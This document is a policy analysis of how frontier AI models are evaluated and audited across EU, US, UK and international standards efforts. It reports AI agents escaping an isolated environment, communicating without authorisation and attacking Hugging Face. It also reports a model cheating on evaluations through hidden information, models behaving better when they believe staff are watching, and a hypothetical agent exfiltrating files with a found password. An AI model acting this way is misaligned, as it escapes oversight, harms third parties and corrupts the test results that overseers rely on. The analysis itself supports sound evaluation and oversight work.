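The Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from high-risk systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them.

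The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice to explain how companies could comply. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the text. They started on 30 September 2024, published three drafts and took comments from more than 1,000 participants. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after its legal deadline.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes much closer to frontier AI evaluation than anything JTC 21 has written. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must use state-of-the-art evaluations, which could include attacks on the model's safeguards or trials measuring how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Evaluators must make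 a serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities. Their results must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities in Paskov and colleagues' proposal for an evaluation taskforce.

Companies must normally also let qualified independent evaluators test the model. They are exempt if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for suitable evaluators and find none. The second exemption could matter while the field has so few specialists.

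The code leaves companies to choose their own test questions and the score that should stop a release, and to justify these choices to the AI Office. This made the code quicker to write and should help it stay useful as new models appear, but two companies could follow it with tests of very different difficulty.

Drafting the code quickly also left some questions to be answered later. One commitment requires companies to assign four responsibilities for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report that explains this requirement and includes a detailed checklist. The code and the report together took 25 months, slightly longer than JTC 21 needed for its quality management standard after the Act was final. However,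 companies could use the code for the last 15 of those months.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so.

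Critics say the code lost important protections during drafting. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider, and it is not among the four risks in the final code. Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained about JTC 21, also criticised the drafting because model developers had meetings with the chairs that other participants did not.

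Energy use caused a further dispute. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Anjinho investigated possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on reporting energy consumption. She closed that inquiry in October 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) suggests she thought the Commission had more to do. The code was written outside the standards bodies, but it evidently still faced lobbying and complaints about what it omitted.

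### How far the two can be compared

| | Standards for high-risk systems | Code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | JTC 21 experts, through national bodies | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| First finished text | 38 months after the request | 9 months after work began |
| Delay past the original deadline | About 15 months | About 10 weeks |
| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance once cited | A way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption |
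| Main users | Providers of many kinds of AI product | A small number of model developers |

Comparing the code's nine months with JTC 21's 38 makes the standards bodies look worse than they deserve. Work on the code began after the Act was final, so it is fairer to count JTC 21's time from that point, which gives 24 months. The code was also written for a few large companies, several of which had already published safety frameworks and run many of the evaluations it describes. JTC 21 has to write requirements that a small business with a hiring tool can apply by itself. Even so, the code was complete after nine months, while JTC 21 had finished only one of its standards after 38.

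The best defence of the slower procedure is the difference in legal effect. If a harmonised standard sets too weak a requirement, every company that follows it can claim the presumption, and the authorities have to prove that the company broke the law anyway. A weak passage in the code does less damage because the AI Office can still decide that a signatory has not done enough. Because a harmonised standard gives companies such strong protection, it is reasonable to spend longer on it and to let consumer groups and trade unions argue over it. Parliament and the member states can also formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

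This defence is more convincing for bias in hiring software than for tests of frontier models, because consensus about what counts as unfair treatment is valuable in itself. A legal presumption could, for example, protect a company for passing a cyberattack test that had become too easy for its newest model.

The Act would allow the two approaches to be combined. Article 40 lets harmonised standards cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, and companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. The code's contents could therefore legally be moved into standards in stages. The easiest parts to move would be its rules on validity, reproducibility and who is responsible for risk. But the standards JTC 21 is now writing concern high-risk systems, so the code will probably remain the EU's main text on frontier AI evaluation for several more years.

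## Evaluation groups that work inside or alongside standards bodies

Some governments have tried to keep their evaluators close to standards work, although the EU's code of practice came from outside the standards bodies. The United States set up its AI safety institute inside NIST, which also coordinates the government's part in AI standards, while Britain kept its institute separate from BSI, the national standards body. Singapore has taken its own testing methods to SC 42, where the benchmark consortium MLCommons is working on the same project.

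Putting evaluators inside NIST falls well short of fully merging them with a standards body. NIST researches measurement, publishes voluntary guidance and sends staff to standards committees, but in the American system a government agency is only one participant among many, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). NIST can therefore publish a test method without a vote by national bodies, but the method then lacks the standing that an ISO standard has in trade agreements and foreign laws.

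### Three names for the American institute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, then less than two years old, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). According to NIST, CAISI's tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and working to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

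By October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov reports that the change followed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center's work seems to have changed less than its terminology.

CAISI has continued testing under each of its names. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed agreements that let the government test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI also chairs a taskforce that includes specialists from the defence, energy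 and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

The figure of 40 is hard to interpret, because an evaluation could be anything from an afternoon of automated questions to weeks of work by weapons specialists. Outsiders can check only some of the work. Several of the published evaluations concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAISI shares results confidentially under its agreements with American developers, according to an overview of the agency's AI work by NIST (2026). Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to hand over unreleased models, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

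CAISI built a system that attacks AI agents automatically, keeps the attacks that come closest to succeeding and varies them until one works. NIST says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt in this way. A standard that listed particular attacks would have the same fault, so a standard could instead specify how much effort an evaluator must put into searching for an attack. That requirement should stay useful for longer.

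In February 2026 CAISI began the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative promotes industry-led standards for AI agents, supports open-source protocols and aims to advance research on agents' security and identity. A request for information about agent security drew about 400 submissions. As with phones in Cihon's example, an agent that cannot communicate with other companies' systems is not much use, so the protocols will probably spread more easily than any security tests.

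### What the institute reused and what it had to add

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing in which agents act without instruction and get around their operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on SP 800-61, NIST's existing guide to computer security incident response, and follow a familiar sequence of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They also refer to NIST's general cybersecurity framework and a report on protecting identity tokens, which software uses to prove that it is allowed into a system.

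Suppose a company asks an agent to repair some code during a training run, and the agent finds a password and copies files to an outside server. Staff would still follow much of the ordinary response, such as cancelling the password, saving the logs and finding out where the files went. But cancelling the password does not change the model. It may look for another password when the run restarts, and other copies may already be doing so. Staff must also decide whether to stop the run. The new practices include shutting down undesired behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. CAISSI drew on its own experience of testing frontier models securely, which the older guide could not provide.

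NIST plans to cover most AI incidents in its older guide, SP 800-61, and to handle incidents involving AI agents separately. It developed the plan after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a revised SP 800-61 with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. The separate practices for agents appeared about five months after the workshop. This is close to a staged transfer within one agency, and a later edition of SP 800-61 could include the agent practices once people have used them.

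There was less guidance to build on for evaluating uplift, the help a model gives people with a task. AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guideline from January 2026, covers only automated benchmarks, in which software sets the tasks and scores the answers. It deals with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. It published a draft on uplift on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February.

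Researchers designing an uplift study can use many long-established methods from clinical trials, such as assigning people to groups at random, choosing a sample size and committing to an analysis before seeing the data. But a drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer may replace a model before the last participant finishes. Participants also differ in their skill with AI tools. And researchers have to justify the claim that success at a harmless substitute task predicts success at making a weapon, which takes knowledge of both the weapon and the model that medical statistics can't provide.

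The comment period on the uplift draft lasts 90 days, slightly longer than ISO's 12-week enquiry stage. NIST saves time mainly because it doesn't need ISO's other stages and votes. It can revise the draft after reading the comments and publish the result itself.

### Two evaluation programmes in one agency

ITL launched its own evaluation platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It tests models on data that NIST keeps hidden so that developers cannot train on it. Some participants supply a dataset and a task, and others supply models. A genomics laboratory, for instance, could find out which models work best on its data without running the comparison itself. The first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. At launch the platform had three tests and results for only one model, though NIST (2026)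 anticipates hundreds of tests in its road map.

| | CAISSI's evaluations | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Measure dangerous capabilities, weaknesses in security and the progress of foreign models | Measure performance on practical tasks |
| Models | Frontier models, some unreleased or without safeguards | Any model that fits the platform's interface and rules |
| Source of the tests | CAISSI, other agencies and research partners | Outside organisations that supply data |
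| Results | Some published, some confidential | Public leaderboard |
| Scale in mid-2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May | Three tests |

These two programmes hardly overlap now. A model's score on genomics data does not show whether it could help someone make a weapon, and an open leaderboard would be a poor place for the weapons test. The programmes could overlap more as AITE grows, because CAISSI also runs automated tests of general reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Both already need secure storage for hidden test data and software for connecting to models, which they could share without sharing any tests.

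NIST's written guidance overlaps more than its tests do. In August 2026 the agency published a second draft framework, AI 200-2, whose "TEVV-Athlon" method (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation) helps organisations build their own assessments from a set of events and tools. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says the method has four stages and applies to everything from simple statistical models to agents. AI 800-2 is narrower, covering automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST is also preparing a general AI testing framework to propose to ISO and the IEC.

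A company that wants to evaluate an AI agent could reasonably consult all three documents, and the first step in each is to decide what the evaluation should find out. The documents partly duplicate one another, although their readers and levels of detail differ somewhat. All three came from one agency, which suggests that putting evaluators and standards staff in the same organization does not prevent duplication unless someone also divides up the subjects. NIST has partly done so. CAISI leads on frontier models and national security, while ITL leads on trustworthiness and standards, but both develop measurement methods.

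### NIST's route into ISO and the IEC

NIST calls its proposals to standards bodies "zero drafts". It gathers comments, writes as complete a draft as it can and then submits the text to a standards committee, which should spare the committee some of the early work. The first two subjects are testing and the public documentation of models and datasets.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | NIST announces the project |
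| September 2025 | Comments close on an outline of the testing standard |
| July 2026 | NIST publishes a full draft on documentation; the testing draft is still an outline |
| August 2026 | NIST's AI consortium expects to resume work, with a group assigned to the testing draft |

Once the testing draft is finished, NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. That committee has to propose it as a project, and SC 42 has to accept it. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025), NIST expects no more influence from then on than an ordinary contributor. If NIST submitted the draft in January 2027 and SC 42 took as long as it did over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard would appear in March 2030. A good zero draft could shorten the process, but the votes would still be necessary.

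The outline contains no test tasks, for which such a long wait would be serious. NIST decided against specific technical methods because the field is changing too quickly. The standard would instead define terms and explain how to match an evaluation to its purpose. For example, the outline uses "testing" for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, and "evaluation" for any documented judgement of whether something meets its criteria. A fixed set of questions is therefore a test, while interviews with users could be part of an evaluation without being a test. "Red teaming" generally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the outline says that people inside and outside AI use the term in conflicting ways. Agreement on such terms would help evaluators compare reports and should still be useful in 2030.

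NIST's priorities are consistent with this. In March 2026 it listed terminology and testing methods among the subjects ready for standards, but test datasets and conformity assessment among those that needed more scientific work first. If NIST is right, it is too early for certifiers to issue certificates based on agreed tests of frontier models. Listing testing methods as ready is somewhat inconsistent with the outline, which avoids prescribing any, though general rules for testing may be ready before detailed procedures are.

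In the meantime, NIST staff contribute to projects that SC 42 has already started. They are editing a common data format for reporting AI incidents and working on the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, which includes two parts on red teaming. The most practical advantage of placing CAISI inside NIST is probably that an evaluator who finds a better way to report results has colleagues who attend the relevant committee.

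### Britain's institute and the international network

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the government's science and technology department. It publishes a report on trends in frontier AI and develops tools such as Inspect. It has tested models jointly with its American counterpart several times, according to NIST. In the first joint test, they examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The two institutes could evidently cooperate on technical work despite their different positions in government.

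BSI represents Britain at ISO, so the institute's staff would need to work through BSI to help shape the British vote. Fort's proposal that institutes advise their national standards bodies would suit this arrangement. The institute could also work through the international network of institutes, which includes nine countries and the EU and which Britain is coordinating in 2026. The network cannot issue formal standards, but before the network's first meeting in November 2024, IAPS argued that it could build agreement on safety practices and feed that agreement into formal standards.

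The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test shortly before that meeting, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered models' behaviour in different languages and the testing of AI agents. Joint tests deliberately repeat work, which is useful because it shows which details of a method need a common rule. Once evaluators agree on those details, repeating every test adds much less.

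The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed evaluators should state their objectives, explain their methods, express uncertainty and check transcripts for problems. They had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be or how much information evaluators should share. By the time members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first guidance document. It builds on CAISI's AI 800-2 and adds advice for outside evaluators on bringing out a model's abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

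An American draft from January had therefore influenced guidance that ten members agreed on by July. SC 42 could not have completed a new standard in that time. But the network could move fast partly because it is small, excludes China and asks nobody to change the law. Its guidance does not oblige one country to accept another's results, so a developer might still have to repeat a test. IAPS suggested that sharing results could reduce this duplication, but warned that companies may be less willing to give one institute access if they know others will see the findings. Governments may also hesitate to share results that affect national security.

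Evaluators can use common methods and still keep some information secret. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute recommended that evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name by December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its recent work on general methods, which apply to ordinary benchmarks as well as weapons tests. At the San Diego meeting, participants left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how what it measures could lead to harm. A comparison of mathematical ability does not need one, but omitting it from a safety evaluation would be a real loss, because the score alone would give little help in deciding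 whether to release a model.

### Singapore and MLCommons in SC 42

Singapore has taken a more direct route by proposing ISO/IEC 42119-8, a set of methods for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, which it promoted when SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026. The proposal builds on existing testing tools from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, and on trials of AI assurance in Singapore, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Singapore's AI safety institute also belongs to the international network, so the country can develop methods with other institutes while promoting its own at ISO.

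Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives the project's full designation as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8. "AWI" means that it was an approved project, and "TS" that it was for a Technical Specification, which needs no full enquiry stage. Even so, more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend the April meeting, and many of them may want changes.

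MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with more than 125 member organisations, is contributing to the same document. Its AILuminate benchmarks test whether generative AI gives unsafe responses or yields to attacks. MLCommons says two earlier parts of the 42119 series already cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. This is a modest form of adoption, since a company can follow a standard without using every example in it. But citing a benchmark has a practical advantage over copying it into the text, because MLCommons can replace its questions without waiting for the committee.

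MLCommons wants to make this division of labour general. ISO would set broad objectives, and benchmark organisations would turn them into precise measurements that they revise frequently. This is close to the split that Roberts and Ziosi preferred, although MLCommons could benefit from it because its own benchmarks could become the usual way to show compliance. Someone would have to check that each new version of a benchmark still served the standard's objective. Otherwise an easier benchmark could weaken the requirement without any change to the standard.

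The consortium's favourite precedent is the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for safety. The consortium says the share of cars with five stars in one large market rose from almost nothing to at least 86% over several decades. This is encouraging if the ratings led manufacturers to build safer cars, but a test that gives most products top marks no longer distinguishes very well between them. AI benchmarks can reach that point much sooner, so the power to revise them matters more than it does for car ratings.

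SC 42 is also studying benchmarks on its own. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, a 21-page technical report SC 42 published in July 2026, considers whether benchmarks could have different grades for systems of different complexity and use. The report costs 135 Swiss francs, while NIST's draft guidelines are free, a small advantage for a university group or a new evaluator with little money.

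### How much location explains

Counting the reports or evaluations produced by the American and British institutes would not show which parent organisation works better, because other differences between the institutes also affect their output. Their budgets differed from the start. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, while the American institute began with about $10 million. The United States can more easily offer classified information from its own agencies, and most of the leading Western developers are American companies.

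The American institute's history makes it a little easier to separate the effects of location from those of politics, because the institute stayed inside NIST while its stated mission changed substantially in 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, also called for evaluating whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Being inside a respected measurement agency did not keep political priorities out of the work. Britain's institute, which is outside the national standards body, also changed its mission that year, replacing "safety" with "security" in its name.

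A comparison of two NIST documents is more informative about procedure, because AI 800-2 and the zero draft on testing come from the same agency under the same administration. AI 800-2 appeared as a full draft in January 2026 and influenced international guidance six months later. The zero draft, which NIST intends for ISO and the IEC, was still an outline in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. This supports the view that evaluators can spread a method faster by publishing it themselves. However, this is only one pair of documents, and a framework for every kind of AI system is harder to write than a guide to one kind of test. NIST also has not said when work on AI 800-2 began.

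Fast publication does not show that a method improved safety. NIST sketched in a 2026 report how to judge whether AI standards achieve aims such as promoting innovation, minimising harm and increasing public trust. Researchers could similarly track individual evaluation methods, recording when evaluators first used each one, when others adopted it and whether it found problems that developers then fixed. Comparing methods that tested for the same danger but took different routes would reveal more about a merger than comparing whole institutes.

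## Accounting and certification firms and specialist evaluators in frontier AI audits

American AI companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety work, and private organisations will probably do more of the checking than government institutes. Accounting and certification firms have long experience of auditing companies but little of testing frontier models. Specialist evaluators have the opposite problem. Since September 2026 both groups have had a reason to compete for the work, because a White House agreement created demand for it without defining who is qualified to do it.

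### What six companies promised

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a single page of commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The promises are voluntary, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called them morally binding.

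The outsider's task is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Accounting firms routinely do this kind of work. If a company has a filter that should block requests for help with cyberattacks, an auditor can confirm that the filter was switched on, that staff received its alerts and that somebody dealt with them. But a filter can work as the company intended and still miss most attacks, and finding that out takes someone who knows how to attack it.

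The accord sets no testing method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They can probably do this much faster than an ISO committee, but nobody outside the group can vote or appeal.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to on 3 December.

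| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Oddly, the companies will also hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards to audit against. An auditor could spend that month suggesting improvements, but it would later be judging its own advice. The three months between the accord and the hiring deadline are also too short to set up accreditation. The specific rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers came 18 months after ANAB began accrediting them.

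The auditor's job changed slightly between September and December. The accord allowed an "auditor or evaluator" to check controls. The December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mentions only an auditor, but one who will "monitor model safety", which sounds more like an evaluator's work. A company could probably satisfy either version with an auditor or an evaluator.

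By the end of September, Anthropic had arranged to bring in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They will test safeguards, attack models to find weaknesses and assess whether models behave as people intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. The arrangement is not exclusive for either company. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

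### The audit firms' case

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic to ISO/IEC 42001. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of a definition of an auditor a critical gap. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the worst risks. Customers might then read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

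Desai's remedy is for assessors to adopt practices that audit firms already follow. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships before starting, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to an independent quality review. In financial audits, for example, a senior accountant who did not work on the audit reviews the main judgements before the firm signs the audit report.

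Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that rules would protect the public and also keep careful auditors from being undercut by firms that do less. Customers find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, so without rules they tend to choose the cheaper one. BSI gave much the same warning about British firms in 2025.

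Schellman and A-LIGN both sell this work, and entry rules based on accreditation would favour firms that are already accredited over a non-profit with 40 researchers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does mean someone else should decide which qualifications matter, since a firm can have excellent independence rules and nobody on staff who can judge whether a model helped a novice with virology. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary expertise and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

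### The evaluators' skills and numbers

Specialist evaluators can find things that an inspection of records would not. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and found that hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. A certifier who accepted the model's score would have missed the cheating and overestimated what the model could do without it.

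There are few specialist evaluators, and money is no longer their only difficulty. *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) gives figures for two of these evaluators.

| | METR | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Non-profit | For-profit start-up |
| Main work | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour | Benchmarks for tasks in particular industries |
| Staff | Fewer than 50 full-time | About 30, up from 8 earlier in 2026 |
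| Funding | About $71 million in commitments over six months, against $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | $40 million round in August 2026 |

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the group still struggles to hire enough researchers. Audit firms could help without running any model tests. If accountants interviewed an AI company's managers and checked who approved a release and whether the company had followed its own policy, METR's researchers could spend their time on the model.

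Some tests also have costs that a standard audit fee would not anticipate. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost up to $1 million before testing began. An AI company suggested letting the model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean attacking other people's software.

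More money and staff would not solve the underlying scientific problems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from single models to systems of several agents adds more sources of variation, and called the situation "a mess". Accreditation would not help much, because an accredited laboratory would still get unreliable results from an unreliable test.

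Evaluators also have ties that could bias them. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. An evaluator who expects disaster might usefully look harder for danger, but might also read too much into an ambiguous result. Publishing methods and having someone with different views check the interpretation would help with either kind of bias.

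### Working inside a developer

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published an open letter about embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce and other evaluators that may do this work. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions.

| Condition | What a developer would have to accept |
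|---|---|
| Independence | It does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and makes no payment that depends on the findings |
| Different viewpoints | Several organisations take part and can say where they disagree |
| Transparency | Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after limited redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators can report bad news without facing a lawsuit or losing their funding |
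| Access | Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one to one |

The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, which defines terms of this kind for evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, adopted it early. AEF-1 is a good candidate for staged transfer because it governs the relationship between evaluator and developer and leaves the choice of tasks to the evaluator.

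METR's work at Anthropic shows why the terms matter. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* describes unprecedented access, including figures on training and computing power, test results for internal models, forecasts and interviews. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important.

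Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details might help other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, because much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

Financial audits are similar in that shareholders rarely see an auditor's working papers. They can still put some trust in the signed opinion because auditors follow published standards and, in the United States, an oversight board can inspect the papers. METR has no equivalent, but an outside reviewer who could read the redacted material under the same confidentiality rules would fill this gap. Audit firms have far more experience arranging such reviews than AI evaluators do. The reviewer would still need technical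 experts, since the difficult question at Anthropic was how to interpret the evidence.

Other critics doubt that anyone can work inside a company and stay independent of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Scientific American that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays start to see the staff as friends. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). These two views are hard to reconcile. Rotating the evaluators every few months might be a reasonable compromise, though some of what they had learned would be lost.

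Embedding evaluators in an AI company could change the test results. Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied whom a model believed it was talking to, and found that models answered more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account may see slightly better behaviour than the public gets, and should repeat important tests from an ordinary account. The written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes the problem harder to detect.

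### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him the problem was his communication with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

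Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that he feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

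OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter describes. The company says the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors and agrees with the former employees that monitoring is important.

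Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees say they never received it. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules on what staff could tell METR were unclear. Either way, the dispute matters for audits because evaluators learn a great deal from what employees volunteer, and employees who fear for their jobs will volunteer less. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but does not explicitly protect the employees who talk to them. A contract could set out in advance what staff may share, with whom, and who settles disputes.

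### Assurance levels for frontier audits

AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Brundage wrote its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, with many co-authors. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, so several of their employers could gain from a larger audit market.

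*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | How the auditors work | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
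| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

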